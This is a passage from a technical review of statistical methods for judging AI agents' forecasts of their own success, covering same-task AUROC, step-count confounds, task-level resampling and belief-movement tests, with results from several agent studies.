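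Runs may still contain useful evidence. The forecaster used only fairly crude features of the run, and a model that could interpret the agent's work might have extracted more. The history baseline also needs repeated attempts, which a user with a new task doesn't have. But beating the average success rate doesn't show that a monitor detects trouble in a run, because it might only be identifying hard tasks.

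### Pooled and same-task AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a forecaster never looks at a run and gives every attempt at the first task a 0.9 probability of success and every attempt at the second 0.1.

The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the forecaster ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair the wrong way round. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same task, so their forecasts tie. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. If we compare only attempts at the same task, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.50.

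Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × same-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × cross-task AUROC,

where λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task. In the Django example, λ is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that it was about 0.0007. The pooled figure then reveals almost nothing about whether a forecaster can tell a good attempt from a bad one. With one attempt per task, as in many benchmarks, λ is zero.

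The next table shows their results for SWE-agent runs by three Llama models. "Same-task" here means the same task attempted by the same model.

| Evidence available | Pooled AUROC | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Success rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

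The forecaster that ignores the run has the highest pooled AUROC. But the monitor's same-task AUROC rose as attempts progressed, and the loss of short runs doesn't explain the rise, so its forecasts did reflect new information about individual attempts.

Even that signal disappeared with a stronger model. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, same-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was at least 0.66. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent had done anything. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (correlation −0.66). Same-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

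Bulut found a similar gap in mathematical reasoning. A probe that read a model's activations after only four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its same-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. In a follow-up analysis, probes fitted to individual problems detected an early signal in three of them. In two of these, failed attempts were much shorter because the model had answered without reasoning. An average near 0.5 can therefore include a few tasks on which failure is predictable from the start.

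Even an honest forecaster has a same-task AUROC of 0.5 before the first action, because every attempt at a task then has the same prefix and therefore the same q. An honest forecast should also reflect task difficulty. A forecaster that recognises only difficulty is useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but deciding whether to stop a run requires knowing how that attempt is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that early monitors fall far short of the same-task accuracy needed to make stopping runs worthwhile.

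Same-task AUROC can only use tasks with at least one success and one failure, which made up 22% of the model-task combinations in the SWE-agent data. The evaluator also has to choose how to weight these tasks in the average. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight them by their number of success-failure pairs, so tasks run many times count for more, while Hathidara weights them equally.

Bulut points out that the history baseline ranks runs of the same task backwards if it uses the success rate of the task's other attempts. On the easier Django task, a successful attempt has eight successes among its nine other attempts, while the failed attempt has nine. Leaving out each run's own result therefore produces a same-task AUROC of 0 and lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81. The right same-task reference for "no knowledge of this attempt" is still 0.5.

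Even when each task has only one attempt, an evaluator can check whether information from the run improves a forecast made from the task alone. Bulut tested this using signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning. Adding them raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, which is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one.

### How the step number inflates results

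Many evaluations pool the forecasts from every step of every run, label each with its run's outcome and compute a single AUROC. If failed runs last longer, most late steps come from failed runs, and a forecaster can score well just by lowering its forecast of success as the step count rises.

Suppose again that every successful run takes 5 steps and every failed run takes 20. A forecaster starts every run at the same confidence and lowers it by one point per step, so its forecast depends only on the step number. Its AUROC over all steps is 0.875, because a randomly chosen step from a failed run usually comes later than one from a successful run. At any one of the first five steps, its AUROC is 0.5, because every run has the same forecast at that step.

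Hathidara separates these effects by changing which steps are compared. The pooled version compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one. The between-task version gives every step its task's average confidence, so only differences between tasks affect the result. The within-task version compares steps from attempts at the same task, and the depth-matched version also requires the same step number. Each comparison has a baseline that ranks steps by number alone, with earlier steps higher.

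The table gives the results for an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks.

| Steps compared | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, any task | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| First three steps, any task | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| All steps, same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Same step, same task | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Counting steps predicts the outcome better (AUROC 0.817) than the agent's forecasts do (0.740). Comparing attempts at the same task doesn't remove the effect of length, because failed attempts still last longer. The depth-matched AUROC of 0.633 (interval 0.565 to 0.715) is the best evidence that the agent's forecasts reflected how its attempt was going.

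Over the first three steps, the agent's forecasts distinguished between tasks better than between attempts at the same task. The between-task AUROC was 0.825, while the within-task AUROC was 0.606, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.696. The interval is wide because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

Long failures distort the Brier score as well. About 20% of this agent's runs succeeded, but successful runs supplied only 5.7% of the steps. A constant forecast of 0.057 therefore has a Brier loss of 0.054 over all steps, compared with the agent's 0.250. Over the first three steps, the best constant forecast has a loss of 0.161, compared with the agent's 0.229. The agent could cut its loss over all steps by nearly 80% by learning to forecast 0.057 at every step, and Hathidara attributes much of the improvement from training to this kind of adjustment.

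A forecaster can legitimately use the step number. If long runs usually fail, it should lower its forecast as a run continues. A fair baseline for step t is the success rate among past runs that were still going at step t. In the example with 5 and 20 steps, that baseline is 0.5 up to step 5 and 0 afterwards. A forecaster that beats this baseline is using information about the run beyond its length so far.

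### Resampling by task

Uncertainty intervals should also account for the fact that the steps of a run share one outcome and the attempts at a task share its difficulty. On LiveClawBench, about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between model-task combinations. With three attempts at each combination, treating the attempts as independent makes the standard error of the success rate too small by a factor of about √(1 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 1.5. This factor grows with the number of attempts per task.

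A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks avoids this. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, as many as the original set contains, and keeps every run and every step of each task drawn. The evaluator scores that sample and repeats the procedure at least a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two forecasters, the evaluator scores both on the same draws and takes the difference each time, since a draw with many hard tasks affects both.

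Hathidara resamples tasks for live agents but steps for recorded runs, and warns that the step-based intervals understate the uncertainty. The recorded WebShop test, for example, contained only about 20 successful steps. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 came from 1,024 attempts, but resampling the 128 problems gives an interval from 0.735 to 0.919.

The unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling tasks shows how much a result might change on other tasks of the same kind. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked whether stronger models fail less predictably, they resampled models instead, because 17 models provide only 17 data points for that question, however many runs each completes.

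## Testing whether forecasts move as much as the evidence warrants

Calibrated forecasts can change in ways that no evidence justifies. Suppose that half of all runs succeed and that the agent runs ten checks during each one. Each check passes with probability 0.75 in a run that will succeed and 0.25 in a run that will fail. A reviewer who remembers only the latest check gives a 0.75 probability of success after a pass and 0.25 after a failure. These forecasts are calibrated at every step, because three-quarters of the runs that have just passed a check succeed. But they keep switching between 0.75 and 0.25 until the end, when a reviewer who counted all ten checks would usually be close to certain.

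*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to detect such swings without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. The test compares how far the forecasts move with how much more certain they become.

### Why movement should match the fall in uncertainty

The uncertainty of a forecast F is F(1 − F), which is 0.25 at F = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. As evidence comes in, honest forecasts should move closer to 0 or 1, but only on average. Suppose a run has a 0.9 chance of success just before the agent runs its final tests. The tests pass with probability 0.8, which makes success certain, and fail with probability 0.2, which lowers the chance of success to 0.5. A failure raises the uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.25, and the forecaster is right to become less sure. Averaged over both results, the uncertainty after the tests is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 ×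 0.25 = 0.05, which is 0.04 lower than before them.

The expected squared change in the forecast is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, the same number. The two always match for an honest forecaster. Because the next forecast equals the present one on average, its expected square is

E(F_{t+1}² | H_t) = F_t² + E((F_{t+1} − F_t)² | H_t).

Subtracting both sides from F_t, which is also the expected next forecast, gives

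E(F_{t+1}(1 − F_{t+1}) | H_t) = F_t(1 − F_t) − E((F_{t+1} − F_t)² | H_t).

At each step, uncertainty therefore falls on average by the expected squared change in the forecast. Adding up the steps gives Augenblick and Rabin's result that movement, the sum of the squared changes, has the same expected value as the total fall in uncertainty.

If we count the outcome, 0 or 1, as the last forecast, uncertainty ends at zero, and the expected movement over the whole run is F_1(1 − F_1). With an opening forecast of 0.5, movement should average 0.25 whether the evidence arrives in one test at the end or in 200 small pieces. The forgetful reviewer's movement averages 1.09 over ten checks, more than four times as much. Adding up absolute changes instead of squares wouldn't work as a test, because many tiny, warranted changes can add up to an arbitrarily large total.

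### The four forecasters again

The table gives each forecaster's expected movement in the running example, where the chance of success changes from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Forecaster | Between the two forecasts | Last jump, to the outcome | Total movement | Opening uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overreacting | 0.2025 | 0.1825 | 0.385 | 0.25 |
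| Optimistic | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The last jump is the same as the Brier loss of the second forecast.

The overreacting forecaster moves 54% more than it should. The optimist keeps its forecast at 0.9 throughout the run, which allows an average movement of only 0.09, but half of its runs fail and end with a drop of 0.9. A forecaster that reacted too little, moving only to 0.65 or 0.35, would have a total of 0.205, below the expected 0.25.

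A forecaster that always gives the same probability passes this test, because an honest forecaster without access to the evidence would do the same. The test can therefore detect incoherent forecasts but not uninformed ones. A proper score or a measure of resolution is needed to show whether the forecasts contain any information.

If the test left out the last jump, from the final forecast to the outcome, the other two forecasters would also pass. Between the overreacting forecaster's two forecasts, movement is 0.2025 and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.0475. The optimist's movement and drop in uncertainty are both zero. An evaluator can still include runs with unknown outcomes by using only the forecasts made before they stopped, but needs known outcomes to detect these two forecasters' errors.

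### Testing a set of runs

For a single change, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2F_t − 1)(F_t − F_{t+1}).

This product is positive when the forecast moves towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away. Excess movement therefore means forecasts tend to drift back towards 0.5. The first factor is zero when the forecast is exactly 0.5, so the test can't detect errors in changes that start there.

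Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty over many forecast changes, then divide that average by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 is evidence that the forecasts are not coherent. They also report average movement divided by the average fall in uncertainty, which should be close to 1. A ratio of 1.2 means the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warrants.

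For agents, the run is the safest unit of analysis. The evaluator sums the differences within each run, averages these totals across runs, and resamples whole tasks to get the standard error. Averaging the differences within a run instead would divide by the run's final length, which would again make the weights depend on the outcome.

The overreacting forecaster has an average difference of 0.135 per run, with a standard deviation of 0.36, so the average is two standard errors above zero after about 30 runs. Comparing its Brier loss with an honest forecaster's took about 115 runs, and a real evaluation has no forecaster known to be honest to compare against.

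Small samples can mislead when most changes are tiny. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 0.7% chance of an irreparable mistake, so that about half of the runs succeed. In a successful run, the honest forecast rises slowly from 0.5 to 1, with a total movement of only about 0.003. In a failed run, it drops to zero when the mistake happens, and total movement averages about 0.5. An evaluator whose sample contained only successes, whether by chance or by choice, would find too little movement even though the forecasts were honest. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the test only when total movement across all runs is at least 3, a threshold they chose after simulations. An honest forecaster reaches it after about 12 runs with an opening forecast of 0.5, or about 33 with an opening forecast of 0.9.

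### What a single run can show

Take a run in which the agent's forecasts were 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Five changes of 5 points and one of 30 points give a movement of

5 × 0.05² + 0.30² = 0.1025.

The opening uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the run succeeds, the last jump adds 0.05² and brings the total to 0.105, half the expected 0.21. If it fails, the last jump adds 0.95² and brings the total to 1.005, nearly five times the expected amount.

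Neither total would prove much. Honest forecasts that start at 0.7 have a movement of 0.21 only on average over all the ways a run might go, and a few runs with big surprises can account for most of that average. Augenblick and Rabin's bound implies that such forecasts can move by more than about 2.5, the equivalent of ten swings of 50 points, in at most 5% of runs. There is no useful lower limit, because an honest forecast can approach certainty in small steps that add up to very little movement, as in the 100-step task.

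The first three changes also look odd, because they are all falls and may have been predictable. If an agent lowers its forecast by 5 points at every step, whatever happens, anyone could predict its next change. But three falls in a row can also be reasonable responses to three pieces of bad news, and we need many runs to tell the two explanations apart.

### Errors that raise or lower movement

Augenblick and Rabin describe updating in terms of odds, F/(1 − F). Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is in successful runs than in failed ones. A forecast of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1/4. If the agent then passes a test that successful runs are four times as likely as failed runs to pass, the odds rise to 1, which is a forecast of 0.5.

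A forecaster can give the wrong weight to the old odds or to the new evidence. The model raises the old odds to a power α and the evidence's likelihood ratio to a power β, and both powers are 1 when the forecaster weights them correctly. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 and the agent passes a test, a result 4 times as likely in successful runs as in failed ones. The forecast should rise to 0.5. With β = 2, the forecaster treats the pass as 16 times as likely in successful runs, and the forecast rises to 0.8. With α = 0.5, the forecaster gives the old odds too little weight, and the forecast rises to 0.67.

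The simulated forecasters started at 0.5 and saw 20 signals, each correct 75% of the time, before learning the outcome. The table shows movement divided by the fall in uncertainty when one weight is wrong and the other is 1.

| Weight | Wrong weight on the old odds (α) | Wrong weight on new evidence (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
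| 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.27 |

Forgetting has by far the largest effect. An agent that loses part of its context, or a reviewer that starts fresh at every step, may make this error. Giving too much weight to the existing forecast, a form of confirmation bias, reduces movement by only about a tenth.

Forgetting and overreaction both produce excess movement, so the ratio alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Checking calibration may help, because overreaction makes the late forecasts too extreme, while the forgetful reviewer's forecasts stay calibrated to the end.

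A forecaster built from past frequencies can fail too. The baseball site Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from earlier games that were in a similar state. Over 11,753 games, its forecasts moved 7% less than their fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that baseball may have changed since the earlier games, or that the site may define a similar state poorly. A very detailed definition makes the estimates noisy because few games match it, while a very coarse one drops information that the site used a moment before. For example, suppose a team always wins from 2–0 but wins only 75% of games from 2–1. If the site uses only the current score, its forecast will fall from 100% to 75% when the score goes from 2–0 to 2–1, even though the team is still certain to win. A monitor that reduces an agent's run to a few features has the same weakness.

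### Noise and rounding

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the test counts the difference as movement. If each forecast contains an independent random error with variance σ², every change between forecasts contains two of these errors, which add 2σ² to the measured movement on average. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points therefore adds 0.005 per forecast. Over 50 forecasts this adds 0.25, which doubles the expected movement of an honest forecaster who starts at 0.5.

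An evaluator can measure σ² by asking for the forecast several times from copies of the same prefix. The evaluator can also ask less often. Asking at every tenth step instead of every step cuts the contribution of noise to total movement by nine-tenths. It doesn't change the expected total movement of honest forecasts, which is the same at any set of checkpoints fixed in advance.

Whether to subtract the noise depends on the purpose. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random changes in what a person really believes are a failure of reasoning, not just measurement error. A supervisor who acts on a single answer suffers from the noise whatever its cause, but a researcher who wants to know how the agent weighs evidence would do better to subtract it.

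Rounding usually matters less. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% gave a ratio of 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10% gave 1.094. With stronger or weaker signals, rounding to the nearest 5% gave ratios from 0.986 to 1.050, so small departures from 1 mean little when an agent forecasts in multiples of 5%.

### How people do on the test

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their probabilities as news came in. Across 593,218 forecasts, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. Random error could explain the excess only if its standard deviation were about 13 points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement looks like a stable habit, because people who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the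 second, with a correlation of 0.23 for everyone and 0.71 for those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

An overall ratio near 1 can conceal two opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. They reacted too much to signals that were correct less than 60% of the time and too little to those that were correct at least two-thirds of the time. Betting odds on more than 20,000 sports events showed a similar pattern, moving too much early in a game, when most news is weak, and too little near the end.

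Agents, too, might overreact to a minor warning at step 5 and underreact to a failed test at step 50. Forecast movement should match the fall in uncertainty over any stretch of a run, so the evaluator can choose a step number in advance and test the steps before and after it separately.

### Two simpler checks

The average forecast over a fixed set of runs should, apart from chance, stay constant from step to step and equal the success rate at the end. Suppose 200 runs have an average forecast of 0.70 at step 1 and 0.60 at step 20, with finished runs carried forward. If the change per run has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average change is 0.3/√200 = 0.021. The fall of 0.10 is nearly five standard errors, so the agent either should have started lower or was wrong to lose confidence, and we can tell which by comparing the two averages with the success rate.

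Checking whether the average forecast drifts catches errors that the movement test misses. If an agent always starts at 0.5 and always moves to 0.75 at the next step, the change adds equally to movement and to the fall in uncertainty, but the average forecast rises by 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin compared the two tests in simulations with 100 sequences of forecasts. When the opening forecast was 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, the drift test detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test 6%, about the rate of false alarms. When the forecaster overreacted to evidence (β = 1.2), the drift test detected the error 3% of the time and the movement test 62%.

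The second check tests whether the current forecast predicts the next change. The evaluator fits a straight line that predicts the change F_{t+1} − F_t from F_t, and its slope should be zero. When the overreacting forecaster gives 0.95, the true chance is 0.8, so its forecast will fall by 0.15 on average. When it gives 0.05, its forecast will rise by 0.15 on average. The slope for the change from its second forecast to the outcome is therefore −0.3/0.9 = −0.33. For the forecaster who moved only to 0.65 or 0.35, the slope is +1. A negative slope indicates overreaction, and a positive one means that forecasts tend to keep moving in the direction they already lean.

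Anything else known at step t, such as the step number, the last change, or whether a test has just failed, can replace the current forecast. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examines one such suspected pattern, in which a model's confidence drops when it makes an error and then recovers without good reason. Across four models, there were 117 drops of at least 10 points. Confidence recovered no more after drops at an error than after drops in correct solutions. The difference was −0.07 of the size of the drop (interval −0.26 to 0.12), so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

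### Predictable changes in language models' reasoning

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used the slope as a score to study models as they reasoned about a question. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and which papers a machine-learning conference would accept. They ran each model with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to stick to its first view. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step on a scale from 0 to 1.

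When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 will on average rise by 0.04 more at the next step than a belief of 0.5. The effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Instructing the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none was clearly different from zero.

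He et al. call the pattern belief entrenchment and regard it as a kind of confirmation bias. But a positive slope can also appear when a model corrects a poor first estimate. It may begin with 0.65 when the evidence supports 0.8, then move toward 0.8 as it thinks. The slope shows that the changes in belief were predictable, but not whether the early or the late beliefs were wrong. Outcomes can help to settle this. On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero had higher Brier losses. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The fitted loss was slightly below that at a slope of zero and above it at 0.04, so the more predictable reasoners did worse than the constant forecast. There was no such link for conference papers.

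The models in that study received no new outside evidence while they reasoned, whereas an agent sees new results after every action. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an agent's. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability it implied that each option, such as a particular solvent, was part of the best combination.

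The models' beliefs moved too much at every step and the slope was negative, the reverse of entrenchment. The first update, in which the models abandoned much of what they had assumed before seeing any data, was about three times as large as later ones. This held whether the prompt named the real chemicals or disguised the task completely. These beliefs were about the experiments, not the model's own chance of success, so they are only indirect evidence about running forecasts.

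Akke and colleagues also found that noise can make a perfectly rational agent fail both tests. An error that makes the current forecast too high also makes the next change look too low, which pushes the slope below zero. When they simulated such an agent and added about as much noise as in their data, the slope was −0.035 and excess movement was 0.024 per step, though both should have been zero. The same bias would have made the positive slopes of He and colleagues look smaller than they were, so noise can't explain why those slopes were positive.

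Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the previous forecast, F_{t−1}, whose error is unrelated to the next change. The slope becomes the covariance of F_{t+1} − F_t with F_{t−1}, divided by the covariance of F_t with F_{t−1}. They correct movement by using the fact that two neighbouring changes share one error with opposite signs, so the average product of the two changes is −σ². Multiplying this average by −2 gives the excess to subtract from each step. With both corrections, the ideal agent's results differed from zero by no more than chance would explain. But an agent that overreacts and reverses the change one step later produces the same pattern as noise, so the movement correction can remove that kind of overreaction too. Collecting repeated answers from the same prefix would distinguish noise from overreaction.

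Other work suggests that models' updating depends on when the evidence arrives. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares how models' beliefs about a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy, change with how Bayes' rule implies they should change. The two matched less closely as the games went on. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model given the same observations in a different order could end with different answers, while a standard statistical model always reached the same final state. The language model's confidence also dipped before recovering as observations accumulated. A forecaster that follows Bayes' rule can lose confidence after a surprise, but not predictably, because new evidence never increases its uncertainty on average.

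A model's beliefs can drift even when it receives no new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still visible. Before each answer, they read the exact probability of each option from the model. The model's own answers provide no information about the world, so the average probabilities over many sequences should stay level. With Llama-3.1-8B, these averages shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An agent that sees its own earlier forecasts might show a similar drift at the start of a run, and checking whether the average forecast stays constant over many runs would detect it.

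Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They put a few independently drawn answers to the question in the prompt, and they trained the model so that its immediate probabilities matched those it would give several answers later. The trained models drifted much less on all three sets of questions, and adding the answers to their prompts reduced the drift further.

Less drift didn't reliably improve calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, five prepared answers raised the untrained model's accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same as when it answered once. But its expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, rose from 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the single answer.

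## How agents' forecasts change during real tasks

Agents' confidence rose during real tasks in some studies and fell in others. Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they repaired software, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost most of its confidence while reviewing repairs in progress. In web research, agents' confidence was a poor predictor of the outcome until they had finished.

### Agents forecasting their own success

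Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue after every call and again after submitting its work. They tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 at two reasoning settings as two models. The models were released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1), so all are now at least a year old.

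Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although the researchers had thought reasoning training would encourage agents to notice when they were off course.

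Among the Sonnet models, AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly in runs that went on to succeed and more slowly in runs that failed, so the gap between the two widened and then partly closed. Several of these models separated successes from failures much better when they reflected on their submitted work.

The late rise probably occurs because agents usually submit when they believe the work is done, so their forecasts just before submission may be high whether or not the repair works. Barkan and colleagues carried each agent's last forecast forward to every later step. Since agents rarely needed all 70 calls, the averages near step 70 consist mostly of forecasts made just before submission.

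Every run stays in the average at every step, so this design can test whether the average forecast stays constant, as it should if the forecasts are honest. The Sonnet models failed this test. Their average forecast began above the success rate and, oddly, moved further from it as evidence came in.

Models also stayed overconfident after feedback about their failures. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. If the model accepted a contract, it learned the result before seeing the next one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

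Some models became more careful about which contracts they accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of them, even though its forecasts fell much less. Nearly all the models' decisions were consistent with accepting a contract when the forecast was above some threshold. This suggests that their stated forecasts are related to how they act, although the experiment used single-step tasks with hidden reasoning turned off.

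### A reviewer reading unfinished runs

Kaddour and colleagues asked separate reviewers, using the same model as the agent, whether the agent would complete its task. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The reviewers gave estimates before each run, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and after seeing the finished patch. All three models tested date from November or December 2025.

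The table gives the average forecasts.

| Model | Success rate | Before the run | 25% | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". These drops were almost useless for telling successful runs from failed ones. The average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than in runs that failed (by 0.38).

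AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude, and rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the last two changes could easily be due to chance. For comparison, Claude's forecasts before the run had an AUROC of 0.64, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.78.

GPT's expected calibration error nevertheless improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, because its average forecast moved closer to the 35% success rate.

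### Should the average have fallen?

If the forecasts were calibrated, every average in a row of the table would match the success rate, apart from random variation. This would hold even though each reviewer saw different evidence and remembered nothing from earlier reviews, because calibrated forecasts are right on average however much the forecaster knows. Claude's averages instead fell from 0.64 to 0.17, then rose to 0.61 when the reviewer saw a finished patch. The two averages closest to the success rate of 0.27 were off by 0.10.

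The fall from 0.58 to 0.17 is too large to be due to chance. The change in Claude's forecast had a correlation of −0.20 with the outcome, and the average change differed by 0.08 between successes and failures, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 across runs. With 100 runs, the standard error of the average change is about 0.02, far smaller than the fall of 0.41.

The choice of checkpoints is a more serious concern. Setting them at percentages of a run's final length can make the average forecast drift even when the forecaster is honest. In the earlier example, half the runs succeed at step 5 and half fail at step 20, so an honest forecaster with no other evidence says 0.5 up to step 5 and 0 after that. At the 25% mark, no run has passed step 5, so the average forecast is 0.5. At the 50% mark, the failing runs have reached step 10 and have a forecast of 0, so the average is 0.25.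 That decline comes entirely from the failing runs. Claude's forecasts fell at least as much in the successful runs, so the checkpoints probably explain little of the decline in its forecasts.

The instructions may explain more of the jump from 0.17 to 0.61. The reviewer of an unfinished run had to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion. It may have rated the work as it stood instead of forecasting what the agent would do with its remaining steps. The reviewer of a finished patch had different instructions and material, so the jump doesn't show how one forecaster's estimate would have changed.

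Seeing finished code can also make a reviewer overconfident. In a task on the dark mode of qutebrowser, a web browser, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success before the run because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, forecasts made before the run had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the finished patch (e.g. 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT), though none of the differences is statistically clear.

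### Forecasts during web research

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues studied agents that search the web and read pages to answer questions. They used five open-weight models, whose token probabilities researchers can read: GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2025, and two Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K2.6 from 2026. Each model attempted each of 646 questions eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find online, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

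The AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, was 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at the 90% mark, and 0.85 at completion. Four measures based on token probabilities did worse. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals were no better than stated confidence alone.

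These figures are limited evidence about forecasts of success, because the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, and a useful search can easily occur in a run that fails. Li and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B, with two other prompts that asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer. The forecasts were again weak at the start and sharp at the end. But an agent about to abandon a poor path could reasonably answer 20% to that question and 60% to whether it will eventually succeed. A prompt about eventual success might therefore give more useful early forecasts.

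### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to what they call path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It changed direction twice, and its confidence was down to 55% on the search that led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels. Its confidence then rose to 95%.

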